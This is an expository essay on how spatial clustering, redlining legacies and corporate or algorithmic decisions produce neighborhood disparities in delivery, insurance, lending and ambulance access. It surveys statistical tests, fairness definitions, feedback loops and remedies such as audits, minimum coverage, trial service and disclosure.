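Neighboring census tracts tend to have similar residents, housing and traffic, so 100 tracts contain less information than 100 unrelated places. In an extreme case, the tracts form 10 clusters of 10 identical tracts, and the study effectively has only 10 observations. A standard test based on 100 observations would then underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. A racial gap that seems to have a 1 in 2,000 probability of arising by chance could have a probability of about 1 in 4.

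Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2021), in *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, illustrate the problem with a grid of tiles, each with a high or low value for some trait, such as the minority share. They select six tiles without regard to the trait. If they pick the tiles at random, one group's selection rate exceeds the other's by more than 20 percent about 61 percent of the time. If the tiles have to form a two-by-three rectangle, this happens every time, because every possible rectangle contains four tiles from one group and two from the other. Delivery areas are often connected blocks too, so a company that ignores demographics can easily end up with unequal coverage in a segregated city.

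Moran's I, a standard statistic, measures this kind of clustering:

I = (n ÷ W) × Σ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here n is the number of areas, yᵢ is the value for one area (such as its Black share) and ȳ is the average. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for areas that are closer together, and W is the sum of the weights. Two nearby areas that are both above average, or both below it, raise the total, and a pair with one above and one below lowers it. To test whether chance could explain a high value, the analyst runs a permutation test, which shuffles the values among the areas many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

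Shuffling can show that a trait is clustered, but it is a poor test of whether two clustered traits are related because it breaks up the clusters. Pandey and Caliskan's check on their Chicago fare results may have this weakness because it used randomly selected tracts, which are scattered across the city, while mostly Black tracts are close together. The check may therefore have made the link between race and fares look more certain than it was.

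Majumdar and co-authors, working at AT&T, instead use spatial filtering. They estimate how much of each variable follows broad patterns across the map, subtract that part and test whether the remainders are related. In simulations with Chicago's block groups, unfiltered tests too often found links between variables that were geographically clustered but unrelated, and filtering corrected this. Filtering did not hide the real links that the researchers built into other simulations.

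Majumdar and colleagues then applied the method to Chicago's bike-sharing stations. Before filtering, the number of stations in a tract was related to the Black share of its population, with a p-value of 0.007. After filtering, the p-value was 0.27 or 0.35, depending on the settings, neither of which is evidence of a link. They conclude that clustering "completely accounts" for the original result.

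That conclusion goes too far, because segregation is itself a broad pattern across the map. If a company avoids one side of a city because Black people live there, filtering may remove most of the evidence. Controlling for customer density can also adjust away too much. The p-value and the coverage ratio also serve different purposes. Anyone can count how many Black and white residents live near a station, and those counts describe the city whether or not a test is significant. The test matters when someone uses the pattern to argue that the operator chose locations by race, or that it would do the same elsewhere.

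### From a neighborhood's makeup to a person's race

Census figures describe the people in an area, but they do not show which of them a company served. Suppose an area has 600 Black and 400 white residents, and 500 of them get a service. If all 400 white residents get it, only 100 Black residents do, or 17 percent of the area's Black residents. If all 500 are Black, the share is 83 percent. The area's totals fit both cases and everything between them. If the company offers its service to everyone in an area or to no one, census figures do show who is covered, but not who buys the service or what they pay.

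Lenders face the same difficulty because they usually do not record a borrower's race outside mortgage lending. Many use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from the borrower's surname and neighborhood. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If a borrower with that surname lives in a neighborhood with 4 percent of a city's Black residents and 1 percent of its white residents, the method puts the chance that the borrower is Black at 80 percent.

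According to Black and colleagues, the method became standard after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on it. One interviewee called the method "not perfect" but said the industry could agree on it. It works better for averages than for individuals. A lender that labeled everyone in the example as Black would be wrong about one in five of them.

### Comparing a service area with a HOLC map

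To test whether a modern service area resembles a HOLC map, researchers overlay the two and calculate how much of each modern area falls within each HOLC grade. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2023) did this for 2,919 ZIP code areas, 15,831 census tracts and 44,524 block groups. It also recorded whether a single grade covered at least 50, 75 or 90 percent of each area.

These cutoffs matter because the old and new boundaries rarely match. Noelke, Outrich and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting past to present*, found that 60 percent of 14,639 tracts overlapped areas with different grades. A tract that is 55 percent A and 45 percent D counts as an A tract under a 50 percent cutoff but has no grade under a 75 percent cutoff. Some researchers use the grade at the tract's center, which may not cover most of the tract. Keeping the percentages for all four grades avoids having to choose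 one but makes the results harder to map. Many tracts also include land that HOLC never graded, and Noelke and colleagues suggest that some of it later became part of affluent suburbs.

The next step is to calculate the share of residents the company serves in each grade and compare it with the share that current race and income alone would predict. If the company serves 90 percent of people in A areas and 50 percent in D areas, the gap is 40 points. If a model based only on current racial makeup and income predicts 88 and 55 percent, a gap of 33 points, then most of the resemblance to the HOLC map reflects who lives in those areas today.

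The other 7 points might be a lasting effect of the grades. They might also come from old buildings or nearby factories, which could have led HOLC to give an area a low grade. Even if no difference remained, the maps could still have contributed, because they may have helped determine who lives there now.

### Ambulance access by HOLC grade

In *Rapid Access to Emergency Medical Services Within Historically Redlined Areas*, Berry, Obiajulu and colleagues (2025) made the first part of this comparison for ambulances. They studied 236 cities where 41 million people live in areas that HOLC graded. For each block group, they used average traffic speeds to estimate the drive time from the center of its population to the nearest emergency medical station. They counted everyone in the block group as having rapid access if the drive took five minutes or less, the fire service's benchmark for life-threatening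 emergencies.

The share of residents without rapid access was 4.36 percent in A areas, 5.23 percent in B, 4.52 percent in C and 7.06 percent in D. Access was worst in D areas, but it was worse in B areas than in C areas. The next table compares A and D areas by region. The odds ratio is the odds of lacking access in D areas divided by the odds in A areas, where the odds are the number of people without access divided by the number with it.

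| Region | Without rapid access, grade A | Without rapid access, grade D | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.36% | 7.06% | 2.70 | 1.67 |
| East | 5.35% | 10.91% | 5.56 | 2.17 |
| South | 7.89% | 8.54% | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| Great Lakes | 1.01% | 2.96% | 1.95 | 2.99 |
| Western Plains | 4.51% | 6.80% | 2.29 | 1.54 |
| West | 0% | 0.61% | 0.61 | Cannot be calculated |

The Great Lakes region has the widest disparity by odds ratio, and Rutgers describes the gap as "starkest" there in its summary, *In Once-Redlined City Neighborhoods, Ambulances Still Lag Behind*. In percentage points, the gap in the East is almost three times as large as in the Great Lakes. Tung, Peek and Zakrison (2025) confuse two measures in the commentary published with the study, *Inequities in Rapid Access to Emergency Medical Services Within Historically Redlined Areas*, when they write that D areas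 had "1.6-fold lower access". The share of people without rapid access was 1.6 times as high in D areas as in A areas, but the share with rapid access was 92.9 percent compared with 95.6 percent, a ratio of 0.97. A difference of 2.7 points can still lead to deaths from cardiac arrest, but it is far smaller than the gap in Amazon's Chicago coverage.

Berry and colleagues also overstate their certainty about the size of the gap between A and D areas. They give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.66 to 1.68 for the national odds ratio, as though each of the 41 million residents were a separate observation. But everyone in a block group has the same estimated drive. An average US block group has nearly 1,400 people, and treating each block group as a single observation would widen the interval to roughly 1.3 to 2.1. The true uncertainty is greater still, because neighboring block groups share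 stations. Even so, the gap probably isn't due to chance.

The study did not adjust for present-day race or income, so it cannot show whether the HOLC grade helps predict access once those are known. Residents of the D block groups without rapid access were racially mixed, on average 39 percent white, 28 percent Black and 22 percent Hispanic. Adjusting for population density could widen the gap. Tung and co-authors note that some cities place emergency services where the population is densest, and redlined neighborhoods are often dense, which should give them better access.

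Driving time from a station also differs from an ambulance's response time, because the nearest crew may be busy and the estimates leave out the time a dispatcher needs to handle the call. Rutgers acknowledges this limit, although its headline describes ambulances as lagging behind.

Even with these weaknesses, the study is a useful comparison for the commercial cases. The stations belong to fire departments, ambulance services and rescue squads, which were not trying to predict who would join Prime or buy fiber. If the stations' locations can partly follow the HOLC grades, a similar pattern in a company's service area is weak evidence that its software caused the disparity.

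### Definitions of spatial fairness

The computer scientists Sacharidis and colleagues call an algorithm spatially fair if its outcomes do not depend on location. For a mortgage lender, this means the approval rate inside any region should equal the rate outside it, apart from chance differences.

They test this with a scan statistic, which epidemiologists use to find disease clusters. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applications, including 80 of the 100 from one region. The test compares a single approval rate of 60 percent everywhere with rates of 80 percent inside the region and about 58 percent outside. The observed decisions are about 24,000 times as likely under the two separate rates. But a scan of thousands of regions will find some unusual ones by luck, so the researchers simulate many sets of decisions with one approval rate everywhere and record the most extreme region in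 each. They reject fairness only if the real data contain a region more extreme than nearly all of the simulated ones.

This avoids a fault in an earlier measure, which averaged the differences between areas over many possible grids. That measure scored a simulated lender that made random decisions as less fair than one that approved twice as many applications in one half of the map as in the other. The error arose because approval rates vary widely by chance in areas with few applications.

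Sacharidis and colleagues applied their test to 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America in 2021. On a fine grid, 59 areas differed significantly from the rest. The strongest result was in northern California, where the bank approved 84 percent of almost 8,000 applications, compared with 62 percent nationally. The test did not account for applicants' incomes or credit, so high incomes could explain the result. The test is better suited to finding places to investigate than to proving that a lender treated anyone unfairly.

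Other definitions require similar treatment for places that are close together. *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness* (2022) proposes one version for decisions based on distance, such as a shop's discount for people nearby, and another for decisions based on zones, such as insurance premiums. A sharp boundary like the one around Roxbury would violate either version. But if a premium rose by $10 per block across 50 blocks, next-door neighbors would pay almost the same, while premiums at opposite ends of the city would differ by $500. This gradual change could satisfy such a definition and still follow segregation closely.

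Saxena and colleagues add that blurred boundaries can make decisions harder to predict. A low-income family may stretch its budget to live in a good school district, but it has to know where the district ends.

*Fair Spatial Indexing* (Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2023) focuses on calibration, which means that predictions match outcomes in each area. If a calibrated model predicts that 10 percent of borrowers in a neighborhood will default, about 10 percent do. Calibration protects a neighborhood from a model that exaggerates its risk, but it still allows higher prices where the risk is higher, even if past discrimination contributed to that risk.

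The main objection to these definitions is that treating places equally may not help the groups at risk. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of applicants in each of two neighborhoods, and half the applicants in each are Black. If it approves 40 percent of the Black applicants and 80 percent of the others, it discriminates within both neighborhoods even though their overall approval rates are equal. Saxena and colleagues point out that US law does not generally prohibit decisions based on location alone, and that researchers in this field rarely test whether their methods reduce bias against the groups the law protects. They want researchers to measure outcomes for those groups before and after any correction. This is reasonable, but a test by location can still help an auditor who has no data on race decide where to look more closely.

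Most definitions also assign each person to one place, usually home. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, propose using the set of places where someone regularly spends time. In their example, a lender's model approves 40 percent of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. The combination of places could act as a proxy for religion or income even if no single place would. So far, the researchers have tested their method mainly on simulated data. The method would also require detailed records of people's movements, which few outside auditors have and many people would not want to share.

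Lettich and colleagues also describe a later version of the scan test that comes closer to the legal idea of disparate impact. It compares outcomes within pairs of areas that are similar in legitimate respects, such as income, but differ in a protected trait, such as race. Someone still has to decide which respects are legitimate and how similar two areas must be. A
person who wanted to hide a disparity could also merge the affected areas with neighbors that get good outcomes from the model.

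## Whether data, design or deployment produced the disparities

Companies accused of geographic bias usually point to facts about neighborhoods that they did not create, such as lower incomes or more crashes. Critics point to what the companies did with those facts. There are three main explanations for a disparity:

- Data: the inputs record past exclusion or contain little information about some places.
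- Design: the objective, the cutoff or the unit of area turns a small difference between neighborhoods into a large one.
- Deployment: the company put its decision into effect without checking whom it affected, telling customers or correcting the result.

Data, design and deployment can all explain the disparities on the same map. In the earlier example of an invented city with a 25 percent cutoff for Prime membership, the gap in coverage would have closed if membership had been equal in every ZIP code, if the cutoff had been low enough, or if a manager had looked at the map before launch and added the missing ZIP codes. Since any one of these changes would have been enough, it is more useful to ask which was cheapest and who could have made it than to ask which explanation is the real one.

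### Where harm can enter a decision

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is an influential legal account of how data-driven decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarized the argument for the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The examples come from hiring, but the steps are much the same for a delivery map. An employer has to turn "good employee" into something it can measure, and each definition may affect protected groups differently. A retailer must likewise define "good delivery area". Ranking ZIP codes by their number of members would probably produce a very different map from ranking them by how far residents live from a store.

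Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". A model is not good enough when faulty or skewed data makes its predictions wrong for some people. California's regulator found a similar fault in how Nationwide grouped ZIP codes, and correcting it could make premiums more accurate and more equal. A model is too good when its predictions are right but groups differ in the trait it predicts. Evolv, which made software for employers, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Evolv ignored distance anyway because segregation can link distance to race. If Amazon's account of its 2016 map is accurate, Prime membership was a predictor of this sort, and better data would not have brought same-day delivery to Roxbury.

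Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* why more data fixes some problems and not others. In one example, a model misses heart attacks in women because few of its training records come from women, and adding such records improves it. Another model underrates female job applicants because it learned from people's biased ratings. Adding more ratings of women doesn't help because they carry the same bias.

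The two researchers list seven sources of harm. The examples below apply their list to location.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflects an unfair past | Sale prices that past refusals to lend pushed down | Data |
| Representation bias | The data includes too little about some groups | Home values in areas with few sales | Data |
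| Measurement bias | A stand-in fits some groups worse than others | Broadband subscriptions as a sign of demand where companies offer only slow plans | Data |
| Aggregation bias | One model treats different groups as alike | One valuation formula for new suburbs and for blocks with many neglected houses | Design |
| Learning bias | The objective favors some groups at others' expense | Maximizing the total number of orders | Design |
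| Evaluation bias | The test hides poor results for some groups | Testing home values on a sample from mostly white areas | Deployment |
| Deployment bias | People use a model for something other than its intended task | Asking a general chatbot to choose a neighborhood | Deployment |

The last column is a simplification. Suresh and Guttag use "deployment bias" only for a mismatch between a model's purpose and its use, not for a company's failure to disclose or correct a result. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap.

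*Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time* (Flynn, Guha and colleagues, 2022) has the same overlap. It lists five sources of bias and mentions Amazon's same-day delivery under two of them, residential clustering and feedback loops. The researchers, most of whom worked at AT&T, suggest changing the algorithm to deal with clustering and experimenting with service to deal with feedback loops, so how a company classifies the bias affects what it tries first.

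Missing data can produce geographic disparities. In 2012, Boston released an app that detected potholes from the jolt to a driver's phone. Most smartphone users at the time had high incomes, so the app under-reported potholes in poorer neighborhoods. Combining its reports with census data could have revealed the gap.

### One test for every case

The cases are easier to compare by asking which single change would have removed each disparity, and at what cost.

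| Case | Who or what decided | Change that would have removed the disparity | Main cost | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon same-day delivery, 2016 | Undisclosed, probably with some human involvement | Launching only where couriers could reach every ZIP code | Less profitable routes, slower expansion | All three |
| Amazon Prime in Washington, D.C. | People | Keeping Amazon's trucks in the two ZIP codes | Possible danger to drivers | Deployment |
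| Home internet | Undisclosed investment decisions | Fiber at every address | Years of construction, some of it unprofitable | Data and design |
| Redfin | Managers set minimum prices and the website applied them | Accepting homes at any price | Losses or higher minimum fees | Design |
| Car and home insurance | Statistical models and insurers' staff | One location rate for the whole state | Higher premiums in low-risk areas | Data and design |
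| Chicago ride-hailing | Pricing software | The same fare per mile for every trip | Lower pay for drivers in slow traffic | Unclear |
| Staples and the Princeton Review | Pricing rules based on place | One national online price | Lost sales or lower profits in some places | Design |
| Automated home values | Software fitted to past sales | None known, though better records of homes' condition might reduce errors | Inspections | Data |
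| Chatbots' neighborhood advice | Language models | Removing the buyer's race from the request | Less help for people who mention race for a reason | Data and deployment |

This test identifies where to intervene but doesn't determine who is to blame. Removing a disparity can also cause other harm. If every ride in Chicago cost the same per mile, drivers would have a reason to avoid congested neighborhoods, so some riders might pay less but wait longer.

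The evidence for a design problem is strongest where a company set an explicit rule, such as Redfin's minimum home price. Low home prices in Detroit cannot explain why that minimum was higher there than in the suburbs. Deployment is the clearest explanation in Washington, where Amazon chose the two ZIP codes and did not tell its members.

The clearest disparities did not come from the most automated decisions. People at Amazon made the decision that preceded the collapse of two-day delivery in Washington, while the evidence on Chicago's automated fares is mixed. Barocas and Selbst worried more about accidental discrimination than about employers deliberately using a model to hide prejudice. They argued that prejudiced employers would gain little from such an expensive way to hide their motives, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove.

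### How a lack of service becomes a lack of data

Data and design are hard to separate as causes because a company's past decisions shape its data, creating a feedback loop. A neighborhood without service has no customers and so produces no data about demand, and the company then sees no reason to start serving it.

For example, two neighborhoods would each place 250 orders a month if a company delivered there. The company delivers wherever it forecasts at least 200. Its first forecast is too high for neighborhood A and too low for neighborhood B. Each month, it makes a new forecast by averaging its last forecast with the number of orders it received.

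| Month | Forecast for A | Orders from A | Forecast for B | Orders from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 250 | 192 | 0 |
| 2 | 258 | 250 | 96 | 0 |
| 3 | 254 | 250 | 48 | 0 |
| 4 | 252 | 250 | 24 | 0 |

The forecast for A approaches actual demand. The forecast for B gets worse every month, although demand there has not changed, because the company counts a lack of service as a lack of demand. If it recorded B's orders as unknown instead, the forecast would stay at 192 and B would still have no service. To discover the error, the company has to deliver to B or find another source of information about demand there. After one trial month with 250 orders, B's forecast would rise to 221, above the cutoff.

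*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that a feedback loop between patrols and crime records can run out of control even if every record is accurate. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. The police record only the crimes that the officer finds. If the officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give the first area 48 percent of them.

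If the crime rates are equal, the final division of patrols depends on the starting records and chance. If each area starts with one recorded crime, the first area's eventual share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer visits. In the 10-and-11-percent example, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 38 percent of patrols, instead of none, if reported crimes have 10 percent of the weight. If they have half the weight, the area gets about 46 percent, close to its proper share. Similarly, if a retailer's shoppers type in a ZIP code to see whether it delivers there, the retailer could use those searches to detect some of the demand in excluded ZIP codes, although people who already know they have no service may not check.

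Real companies can also do market research, so their feedback loops may be weaker than the one in the policing model. Flynn and colleagues describe a plausible loop in which companies build charging stations where demand for electric cars is high, and people without a station nearby are less likely to buy an electric car. But none of the studies of Amazon, Redfin or the internet providers measured a loop over time. In Washington, nearly half the residents of the two ZIP codes still belonged to Prime after more than two years of slow deliveries, so poor service does not always drive customers away quickly.

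### Who should correct the disparity

Some people argue that the causes are structural, so a company's model is the wrong place to fix them. Adding a few ZIP codes to a delivery map does not raise anyone's income, and the same residents will still face high insurance premiums and slow internet. Saxena and colleagues disagree, but they acknowledge the worry that fixing a model is a "band-aid" that distracts from the root cause. Barocas and Selbst similarly point out that an employer can offer more training or a more family-friendly workplace instead of treating its predictions about who will succeed as fixed.

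The structural argument is strongest for insurance and home values, where even a perfectly accurate model could show a gap between neighborhoods. It is much weaker for Roxbury, where Amazon started delivering within days, without any change in housing or incomes.

Saxena and colleagues reply that these systems also reshape cities, so the companies that run them share responsibility. They accept that technical fixes cannot replace policy, but want these fixes to keep existing inequalities from growing while slower reforms take effect. In the Nautilus essay *Are Algorithms Building the New Infrastructure of Racism?* (2017), the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein adds that data systems can be as hard to replace as bridges. He says their designers "can't claim ignorance of their impact", because they know that large datasets contain traces of race.

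This argument applies better to fiber networks and warehouses, which last for decades, than to a price on a website. A company's responsibility should also depend on how many alternatives people have. A small brokerage that refuses cheap homes does less harm than the only internet provider in a neighborhood.

Even if a company shares responsibility for a gap, it may not be the one that should pay to close it. Companies can argue that serving unprofitable areas requires public money or a legal duty that applies to all their competitors. In the earlier example of two streets that each cost $100,000 to connect to fiber, the second would bring in $72,000 within the company's ten-year limit, so a public grant of $28,000 would be enough to make building there worthwhile.

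A legal duty to connect both streets would cost taxpayers nothing, and the company would recover its $200,000 from both combined in a little over nine years. But a rival without that duty could connect only the first street, charge less there and take the customers whose payments help pay for the second. The US Postal Service, which has to serve the whole country, has a legal monopoly on most letters partly to prevent this. The case for a subsidy is weaker if a company will not show that it needs one. Amazon and AT&T both cited low demand without publishing the figures behind their decisions.

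Using race to correct a map raises legal problems. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes a paradox in which a decision maker must ignore race to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Adding a ZIP code because its residents are Black would be hard to defend where the law prohibits disparate treatment. A company could more safely measure coverage by race and then lower the membership cutoff for every ZIP code, because the same rule would apply to everyone. A challenger could still argue that the company changed the cutoff for racial reasons.

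Public programs face constitutional limits too. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that the government cannot expressly distribute certain benefits by race, and that it is still unclear when a trait such as residence counts as a proxy for race. A grant program for formerly redlined neighborhoods could raise that question.

Barocas and Selbst connect these disputes to two theories of antidiscrimination law. Under "anticlassification", the law should stop decision makers from sorting people by race, whatever their purpose. Under "antisubordination", it should reduce the disadvantages of groups that society has held back, which may require paying attention to race.

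Deleting proxies avoids some of this conflict but often fails. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that an AI system without access to the obvious proxies will find less obvious ones. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of a bank that cannot legally deny loans because of marital status. A change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts may still help the bank predict default, but only because they are associated with divorce.

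### Checks before and after launch

Checking a delivery map before launch is inexpensive. Bloomberg's reporters ran a similar check from outside the company with census data and free software. But a check helps only if someone acts on the result. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of software for sorting complaints to New York City's government, proposes regular demographic audits and a requirement that the city retrain the model if a disparity exceeds a threshold set in advance.

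The best evidence from the cases is for checking after launch, as California did when it corrected insurance rates at Nationwide and USAA. No check before launch has a comparable result. Amazon promised in 2016 to find a carrier for every ZIP code before entering a new region, and Redfin agreed to build an alert system for unequal price thresholds, but it is unclear how many gaps either measure has prevented.

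Companies also need to keep checking after launch, and to check delivery times as well as coverage, because a coverage map would not have shown the slow deliveries in Washington.

### Minimum coverage

A company can guarantee each area a minimum level of service without making service equal everywhere. Chen and colleagues compared several policies by simulating a city with two regions equally far from the warehouse. About 500 requests came in each day, four-fifths of them from one region, and the city's three vans could not deliver them all.

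| Policy | Orders delivered per day | Share delivered, quieter region | Share delivered, busier region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver as many orders as possible | 248.5 | 5% | 62% |
| Also try to raise the lowest regional share | 233.1 | 46% | 47% |
| Stop accepting orders from a region that reaches a fixed cap | 140.3 | 28% | 28% |

Trying to raise the lowest share reduced total deliveries by only 6 percent. The cap also made service equal, but it did so by refusing orders that the vans could have delivered. Part of the difference comes from the first method's better planning, since the cap did not account for later orders. The results come from invented cities, and real regions may be much more expensive to serve.

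The researchers then simulated a year of deliveries with five vans and one region farther from the warehouse. Customers ordered more when service exceeded their expectations and less when it fell short. At first, ignoring fairness produced 343 deliveries a day, compared with 341 when fairness was considered. By the end of the year, ignoring fairness produced fewer deliveries if customers expected the company to accept at least 70 percent of their requests, but not if they expected 60 or 65 percent. The business case for fairness therefore depends on how easily dissatisfied customers leave.

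A minimum level of service matters more when the service area can change. *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024), a research survey, describes a method that redraws the area during the day to maximize expected orders. Without a minimum, the method could repeatedly leave out the same neighborhoods.

Governments have similar choices when they promise to respond to problems such as potholes and fallen trees within a certain time. A city can change each neighborhood's budget or the order in which crews handle incidents, and Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, model when greater equality would greatly reduce efficiency. *Scaling the Queue* recommends using response-time promises to guarantee minimum service in low-income census tracts, so that residents do not have to rely on the model alone.

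### Trial service

Trial service can correct a forecast that is wrong because the company has little data. *Scaling the Queue* suggests giving extra priority to census tracts with few recent records and regularly moving a random sample of low-priority complaints up the queue. A delivery company could similarly serve a few randomly chosen excluded ZIP codes each month. Saxena and colleagues think such experiments could reveal demand that companies have missed.

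The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. *Scaling the Queue* proposes these measures without showing that they work in a city, and its complaint-sorting models performed poorly on 2020 data held back for testing. A trial can also be too short, because residents need time to hear about a service and join. An internet provider cannot install fiber for just a month, though it could take preorders.

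Trials do little when the forecast is already correct. If people in a neighborhood order less because they have less money, a trial will confirm the low demand. The company or the government would then have to decide whether to provide the service anyway.

### Disclosure

Disclosure has produced the fastest results in these cases, mainly where the company could fix the problem quickly. Publicity ended Roxbury's exclusion within days, but Washington's exclusion continued for more than a year after the lawsuit made it widely known.

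Disclosure also leaves the service unchanged. If Amazon had announced the Washington exclusion, members could have canceled, but those who stayed would still have received their packages late. Disclosure is even less useful to a household whose only internet provider offers slow service, unless it leads a competitor or the government to act.
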